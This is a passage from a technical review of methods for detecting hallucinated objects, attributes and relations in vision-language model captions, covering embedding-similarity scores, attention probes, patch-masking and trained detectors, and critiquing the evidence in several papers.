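| + Output probability and entropy | 71 |

The two similarity scores add 8 points, so they contain information about hallucinations that position and the attention scores lack. The output-based methods are weak detectors alone, but adding them last raises AUPRC by 5 points, probably because they make different mistakes from the others. Over the whole series, AUROC rises from 83 to 89 per cent.

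The gain from similarity might be smaller with a stronger baseline. The series seems to start from the plain token count, since relative position alone has an AUPRC of 56 per cent on this model. Similarity adds a good deal on the other models except Qwen3-VL, where SVAR and PAS contribute more.

Similarity therefore seems to detect hallucinations partly by using the image and partly by tracking the word's position. The published figures don't show directly how well it would work without position, but we can estimate this roughly. Suppose that position and a detector's score are normally distributed, with the same spread for real and hallucinated words, and that the correlation between them is at least 0.70. Given the AUROCs on LLaVA-1.5-13B, GLSim would then correctly order at most about 67 per cent of pairs of words at the same position, and ContextualLens about 66 per cent. Both are well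 above chance but far below the 82 or 83 per cent on the benchmark. The estimate could be off by several points because token positions are not normally distributed.

Zohrabi and colleagues ran such a test on their own detector, HaloProbe, which uses attention and output confidence instead of cosine similarity. They balanced the test data so that real and hallucinated words were equally common at each position. The AUROC of the classifier that uses these internal signals fell from 92.3 to 87.7 per cent, so most of its performance did not depend on position. A classifier that used position, repetition and whether the mention was the first, but no internal signals, reached 81.7 per cent.

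HaloProbe is trained on labelled examples and has more than 4,000 inputs, because it keeps the attention of each head in each layer separate. Its result suggests that a model's internal signals contain much more information about hallucinations than a single similarity score captures. But it still performs poorly when hallucinated words come early in the caption and real ones come late, the reverse of the usual order. Its average accuracy was 62.3 per cent on hallucinated words at positions 10 to 30 and real ones at positions 110 to 130, compared with 52.7 per cent for a version trained in the ordinary way on unbalanced data.

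A detector's settings can also make it more dependent on position. Chen and colleagues chose the layers for newer models by maximizing AUROC and AUPRC on ordinary captions, and Park and Li also tuned GLSim on ordinary captions. If late words are usually the hallucinated ones, this tuning favors layers where the score falls as the caption goes on. Choosing layers using pairs of real and hallucinated words from similar positions would remove that bias, and would need no extra labels if the labelled set contains enough such pairs.

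## Errors that embedding similarity misses

Even a score that depended only on the image would miss some errors. The word and patch embeddings come from the same model, so if the model encodes part of the picture incorrectly, the embedding of a wrong word can still match the patch embedding. The score can also miss errors in captions whose words each match something in the picture but are combined wrongly.

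### When the patches are wrong too

Che, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EAZY*, describe a picture of a fruit stand with bananas and kiwis in which a model also reported apples and oranges. They zeroed the 14 patches that received the most attention from the two false words, and the new description mentioned kiwis but not apples or oranges. Zeroing only three of these patches, all on a papaya, had the same effect. The logit lens decodes these three as "apple" and "orange", so the embedding of the word "apple" probably matches them well. A similarity detector would then count the model's misreading of the papaya as evidence for "apple".

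Averaging over 32 patches, as GLSim does, would limit the effect of three misleading patches. But it doesn't help if the model mistakes a whole object for another, as with the motorcycle seat that resembled a handbag.

*Same Attention, Different Truths* gives evidence of how common such agreement is. In its main experiment, LLaVA-1.5-7B described 500 MSCOCO images. For each hallucinated object, the researchers covered the image regions that the word had attended to most in layers 20 to 27, then had the model write a new caption. If the word disappeared, they attributed the error to a confusing region, such as a round, ceramic-looking area that the model had called a bowl. If the word persisted, as with a microwave in a kitchen that had none, they attributed the error to expectations about the scene. They attributed about twice as many errors to confusing regions as to expectations.

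A region can prompt a false word without matching it, so similarity scores don't necessarily miss two thirds of hallucinations. The logit lens usually decoded the attended patches as something other than the hallucinated object. In examples from the paper's supplement, it decoded the region attended to for a hallucinated handbag as "bottle", for a bicycle as "truck" or "motor", and for a microwave as "vent". A low similarity score could reveal all three errors.

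The same paper turns this into a detector that decodes a word's three most attended patches and accepts the word if any of them gives that word or a close synonym. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, it caught 80 per cent of hallucinated objects, and 79 per cent of its flags were correct. The 20 per cent it missed roughly indicate how often the decoded patches repeat the error, though some misses may come from a filter that skips words with little attention to the image. The detector caught 85 per cent when it decoded one patch and 67 per cent when it decoded five, because each extra patch is another chance to match a false word.

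The masking experiment is weaker evidence about causes. In one example in the supplement, covering a region removed a hallucinated towel, but the model also reworded the whole caption and added a dining table. The towel may have disappeared only because the rest of the caption changed. Che and colleagues found that zeroing the eight most attended patches removed about 80 per cent of hallucinated objects and 10 per cent of real ones. But any disturbance might have had this effect, as with the experiment that edited objects out of LLaVA's patches. A comparison with randomly chosen patches would help to rule that out.

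Che and colleagues also use zeroing to detect hallucinations, flagging an object if it disappears from the new caption. This can catch the hallucinated apples even though the patch embeddings are similar to the word's embedding, and it is close to 80 per cent accurate. But the model has to write a new caption for every object it mentioned, and the method wrongly flags some real objects, mostly small ones or those near the edge of the picture.

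A better image encoder can prevent some of these errors. *Beyond Language Priors* (2026) reports that LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 82.2 per cent of POPE's questions correctly with a weaker encoder and 86.4 per cent with a stronger one. It also finds that text and image are often less similar in hallucinated cases, so many visual errors probably still produce some mismatch that a detector could find.

### Objects with related names

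Words with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings, so a patch that shows one thing can match the name of another. Samyoun and colleagues give the example of a suitcase that raises the score for "briefcase". They also describe a street scene in which a hallucinated bench has a similarity of 0.021, between a real fence at 0.019 and a real bus stand at 0.022, so any threshold that accepts both real objects also accepts the bench.

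The closeness of the three similarity scores has been attributed to related meanings, but all three are barely higher than would be expected from random directions. The scores may be close only because the words and patches had almost nothing in common at the layer used.

Their remedy is ShapLens, described earlier, which scores each patch in an object's box by how much it adds to the best similarity. These scores are Shapley values, a measure from game theory. To calculate them, ShapLens adds the patches in a random order, records how much each one raises the best similarity so far, and averages each patch's increases over many orders.

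Suppose a box has three patches with similarities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, and each patch adds the amount by which it raises the highest similarity so far. If the 0.5 patch comes first, it adds 0.5, and the 0.6 patch later adds 0.1. If the 0.6 patch comes first, it adds 0.6 and the others add nothing. Averaged over all six orders, the contributions are 0.33, 0.23 and 0.03. ShapLens samples 50 orders, weights each contribution by the patch's place in the order, and averages over the patches and several layers.

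It's not clear why this should distinguish a bench from a bus stand. The three contributions add up to 0.6, the best similarity, so without the weights their average is just the best similarity divided by the number of patches. It doesn't compare "bench" with other names.

Another problem is that ShapLens measures how many patches stand out and ignores how well they match the word. It places its threshold 5 per cent of the way from the mean of the low contributions to the mean of the high ones, and appears to do so separately for each object. It flags an object only if the high group holds less than 5 per cent of the contributions. Multiplying every similarity by ten would therefore not change the decision.

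Samyoun and colleagues report an accuracy of 84 per cent for ShapLens on LLaVA-1.5-7B with images from the ADE dataset, compared with 46 per cent for a baseline modelled on ContextualLens. The baseline used a fixed threshold of 0.5, whereas ShapLens adapts its threshold to the scores. There is also something odd about the baseline results:

| Accuracy on ADE | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2-VL-2B | Llama-3.2-Vision-11B |
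|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual embedding | 0.4580 | 0.4596 | 0.4612 |
| Similarity from a separate CLIP model | 0.6600 | 0.6616 | 0.6632 |
| Attention (OPERA) | 0.7316 | 0.7330 | 0.7344 |

Each figure for Qwen2-VL is exactly halfway between the figures for the other two models, as are all 18 of its baseline figures across two datasets and three measures. Separate tests of three models would almost never produce this pattern, so the comparison is not good evidence that ShapLens works better.

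The robustness tests of ShapLens are also worrying, because a measure of visual support should drop when the object is no longer visible. ShapLens's results changed by no more than 0.0003 on average when Samyoun and colleagues covered up to 30 per cent of the image, shifted the boxes by half, or kept only a quarter of the picture. They present this stability as a strength.

A more direct remedy is to compare a word with competing words. *Encoded but Unused* does this for attributes, using a method called VELens. For each patch on an object, VELens applies the logit lens and calculates the share of competing words, such as other colours, that rank below the word being checked. A classifier then combines the results from all layers. Together with a similar test for the object itself, it achieved an AUROC of 95 per cent on LLaVA-1.6-7B and 91 per cent on Qwen2.5-VL-7B at detecting whether the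 patches supported an attribute. These tests relied on human-drawn boxes and fixed lists of competing words. To check the word "bench", a detector would need to find the region itself and have "bus stand" on its list.

### Attributes and relations

Many errors concern objects that are in the picture. *Team eye-be-am at SHROOM-Visions* (Schwartz, 2026) describes an entry to a competition whose organizers had people mark errors in text from five vision-language models. In 38 to 44 per cent of the marked passages, the text misdescribed something visible.

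Park and Li extended GLSim to wrong attributes and relations, using captions of 500 MSCOCO images in which GPT-4o labelled these errors. They scored each phrase, such as "a red car" or "a cat sitting on a table", by averaging the scores of its words.

| AUROC, per cent | Attributes, LLaVA-1.5-7B | Attributes, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Relations, LLaVA-1.5-7B | Relations, Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
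| GLSim | 77.2 | 74.1 | 70.0 | 69.0 |
| ContextualLens | 74.0 | 72.0 | 66.5 | 64.9 |
| Internal Confidence | 74.2 | 70.1 | 69.4 | 62.1 |
| Output probability | 58.6 | 56.9 | 57.1 | 54.9 |

GLSim scores highest in every column, though on LLaVA it scores below the 83.7 per cent it achieves on absent objects.

The results for relations probably don't show that these scores can be used to detect wrong relations. Internal Confidence gives "a dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog" the same score, because it ignores the context of each word. It still reaches 69.4 per cent on LLaVA, less than a point behind GLSim, so the wrong phrases must differ from the right ones in some other way. They may more often contain absent or hard-to-recognize objects, or come later in the caption. GLSim's lead of 7 points on Qwen2.5-VL is more encouraging. A stricter test would use only phrases whose objects are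 all present in the image.

Averaging over the phrase also makes the score worse at catching wrong attributes. If only "red" is wrong in "a red car", the words "a" and "car" can still raise the average. Scoring "red" alone would avoid this.

The patches often contain the information needed to catch a wrong attribute. *Encoded but Unused* examined wrong answers to questions about colour, material and shape. It estimates that the patches held evidence for the right answer in 84.4 per cent of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0 per cent of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's, with conservative lower bounds of 77.5 and 61.0 per cent. If a model calls a red traffic light green, a detector that compared "green" with "red" at the light's patches would therefore have a good chance of catching the error.

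Errors about materials may be harder to detect. Zhang, Zhan and Wang (2026), in *When Visual Signals Mislead*, asked three models yes-or-no questions about attributes that objects did not have. The models wrongly answered "yes" in 44 per cent of cases for rubber, 42 per cent for paper and 26 per cent for leather. They conclude that misleading visual signals, rather than the language model's priors, cause such errors.

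Their main evidence is a set of rank correlations with the wrong answers. For what they call the visual signal, the correlations were 0.755, 0.760 and 0.835 in the three models. But this signal is the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" when it sees the picture, which determines the answer. If a share $p$ of the answers is wrong, a signal that separates right from wrong perfectly has a rank correlation of

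$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{3p(1-p)}$$

The paper's error rates give values of 0.255, 0.260 and 0.367 for $p$, and the formula then yields 0.755, 0.760 and 0.835. The reported correlations are therefore true by construction and are not evidence about the cause.

Zhang and colleagues measured each model's bias towards answering "yes" by showing it a grey picture, and found that this bias correlated only weakly with the wrong answers (0.07 to 0.18). Correcting for it lowered the rate of wrong "yes" answers about colours by 11 to 17 points, but did nothing for materials in two of the three models. If a model encodes a denim jacket much like leather, the jacket's patches may match the word "leather", and a similarity score would then accept the error.

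### Objects that the user suggests

A question can also influence the hidden states. In *Reading and editing the visual workspace of a vision-language model*, a July 2026 post, a blogger asked LLaVA-1.5-7B "Is there a lamp in this image?" about 39 pictures without a lamp. The answer was yes for all of them and for every picture with a lamp, so the answers didn't distinguish the two groups.

The blogger then used the Jacobian lens to look for the word at the image patches. This method from Anthropic estimates how a small change in a hidden state affects the words the model writes now or later. Out of 32,000 vocabulary entries, objects in the picture had a median rank of 16. The absent lamp ranked 111th, and absent objects that the question didn't mention ranked 430th. The logit lens showed the same pattern, with ranks of about 11, 282 and 3,142. The ranks therefore still separated the lamp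 from objects in the picture, but less clearly than they separated the unmentioned objects.

This could only happen because the question came before the image. According to the post, that order let the patches attend to the word "lamp". LLaVA normally receives the image first, which prevents this, and according to *Encoded but Unused*, the same is true of Qwen2.5-VL. Part of the difference may also come from the words themselves. If "lamp" ranks higher than other absent objects in every picture, the question needn't be the cause. Measuring the rank of "lamp" in the same pictures without the question would test this.

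In some models, the prompt can affect the image embeddings even when the image comes first. InstructBLIP's connector reads the user's instruction while it extracts information from the image, and PaliGemma lets the patches attend to the prompt. In a conversation, a user may also mention a lamp before uploading the picture.

The question can change the other vectors in the comparison even when it doesn't affect the patches. The embedding of "lamp" in an answer reflects the question, and so does the embedding of the last prompt token, which GLSim uses for its scene term. A prompt that names a lamp might therefore raise GLSim's score for "lamp". The standard captioning tests can't reveal this because their prompt names no object. One precaution would be to take the last prompt token's embedding from a separate run with a neutral prompt.

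Another approach is to ask the model to choose between two objects. When the blogger asked which of two objects was in the picture, such as a lamp or a dog, the model gave exactly the right word in 75 of 78 trials. Two of the other three answers were "Dalmatian" for a dog. A detector would have to find a suitable alternative to offer, perhaps the object that best matches the patches.

### Models that don't share their hidden states

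Computing similarity scores requires the model's hidden states, but companies that offer a model only through an online service usually provide just the text and sometimes word probabilities. Researchers can instead give the picture and the finished caption to a second, open model and use its hidden states, as Chen and colleagues did when they combined one model's captions with another's signals.

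Schwartz's competition entry, from September 2026, takes the same approach but uses a trained classifier instead of cosine similarity. The competition did not disclose which model wrote each text. Schwartz had Qwen3.5-VL, an open model with 4 billion parameters, read the image, the prompt and the text. For each token, the classifier, a small network, receives the hidden states of that token and the one before it from layer 16 of 32 and estimates the probability of each of five kinds of error: invented content, wrong descriptions, misread text, wrong counts and anything else. It can therefore learn to catch errors that a similarity score isn't designed to find.

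The previous token seems to matter little. In tests on English, replacing its hidden state with a second copy of the current token's hidden state lowered the results by at most 0.008. The choice of layer also mattered fairly little, since layers 16, 19 and 31 gave almost the same results.

The competition measured the rank correlation between the predicted probability of an error at each character and the annotators' markings, averaged over four languages:

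| Detector | Correlation on the test set |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-VL-397B, prompted to list the errors | 0.355 |
| Trained 4-billion-parameter detector | 0.454 |
| Both combined | 0.485 |

The small detector did much better than the large model on average, although the large model did better in English. Schwartz's final entry placed between sixth and eighth in each language, out of 21 to 28 teams. A detector with a correlation below 0.5 can still make many mistakes. These figures can't be compared directly with the AUROC of similarity scores.

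A second model with a different encoder could also help with shared errors, because it might not mistake a papaya for an apple. It won't help if both models make the same mistake.

The detector's main drawback is the amount of labelled data it needs. Schwartz trained it on about 13,600 human-labelled examples, far more than GLSim would need to choose its layers and threshold. Training took about 4 hours on one H100 chip. Schwartz also used the large model to generate 67,500 artificial examples, which took 363 chip-hours. Those examples raised the small detector's correlation on validation data from 0.451 to 0.457.
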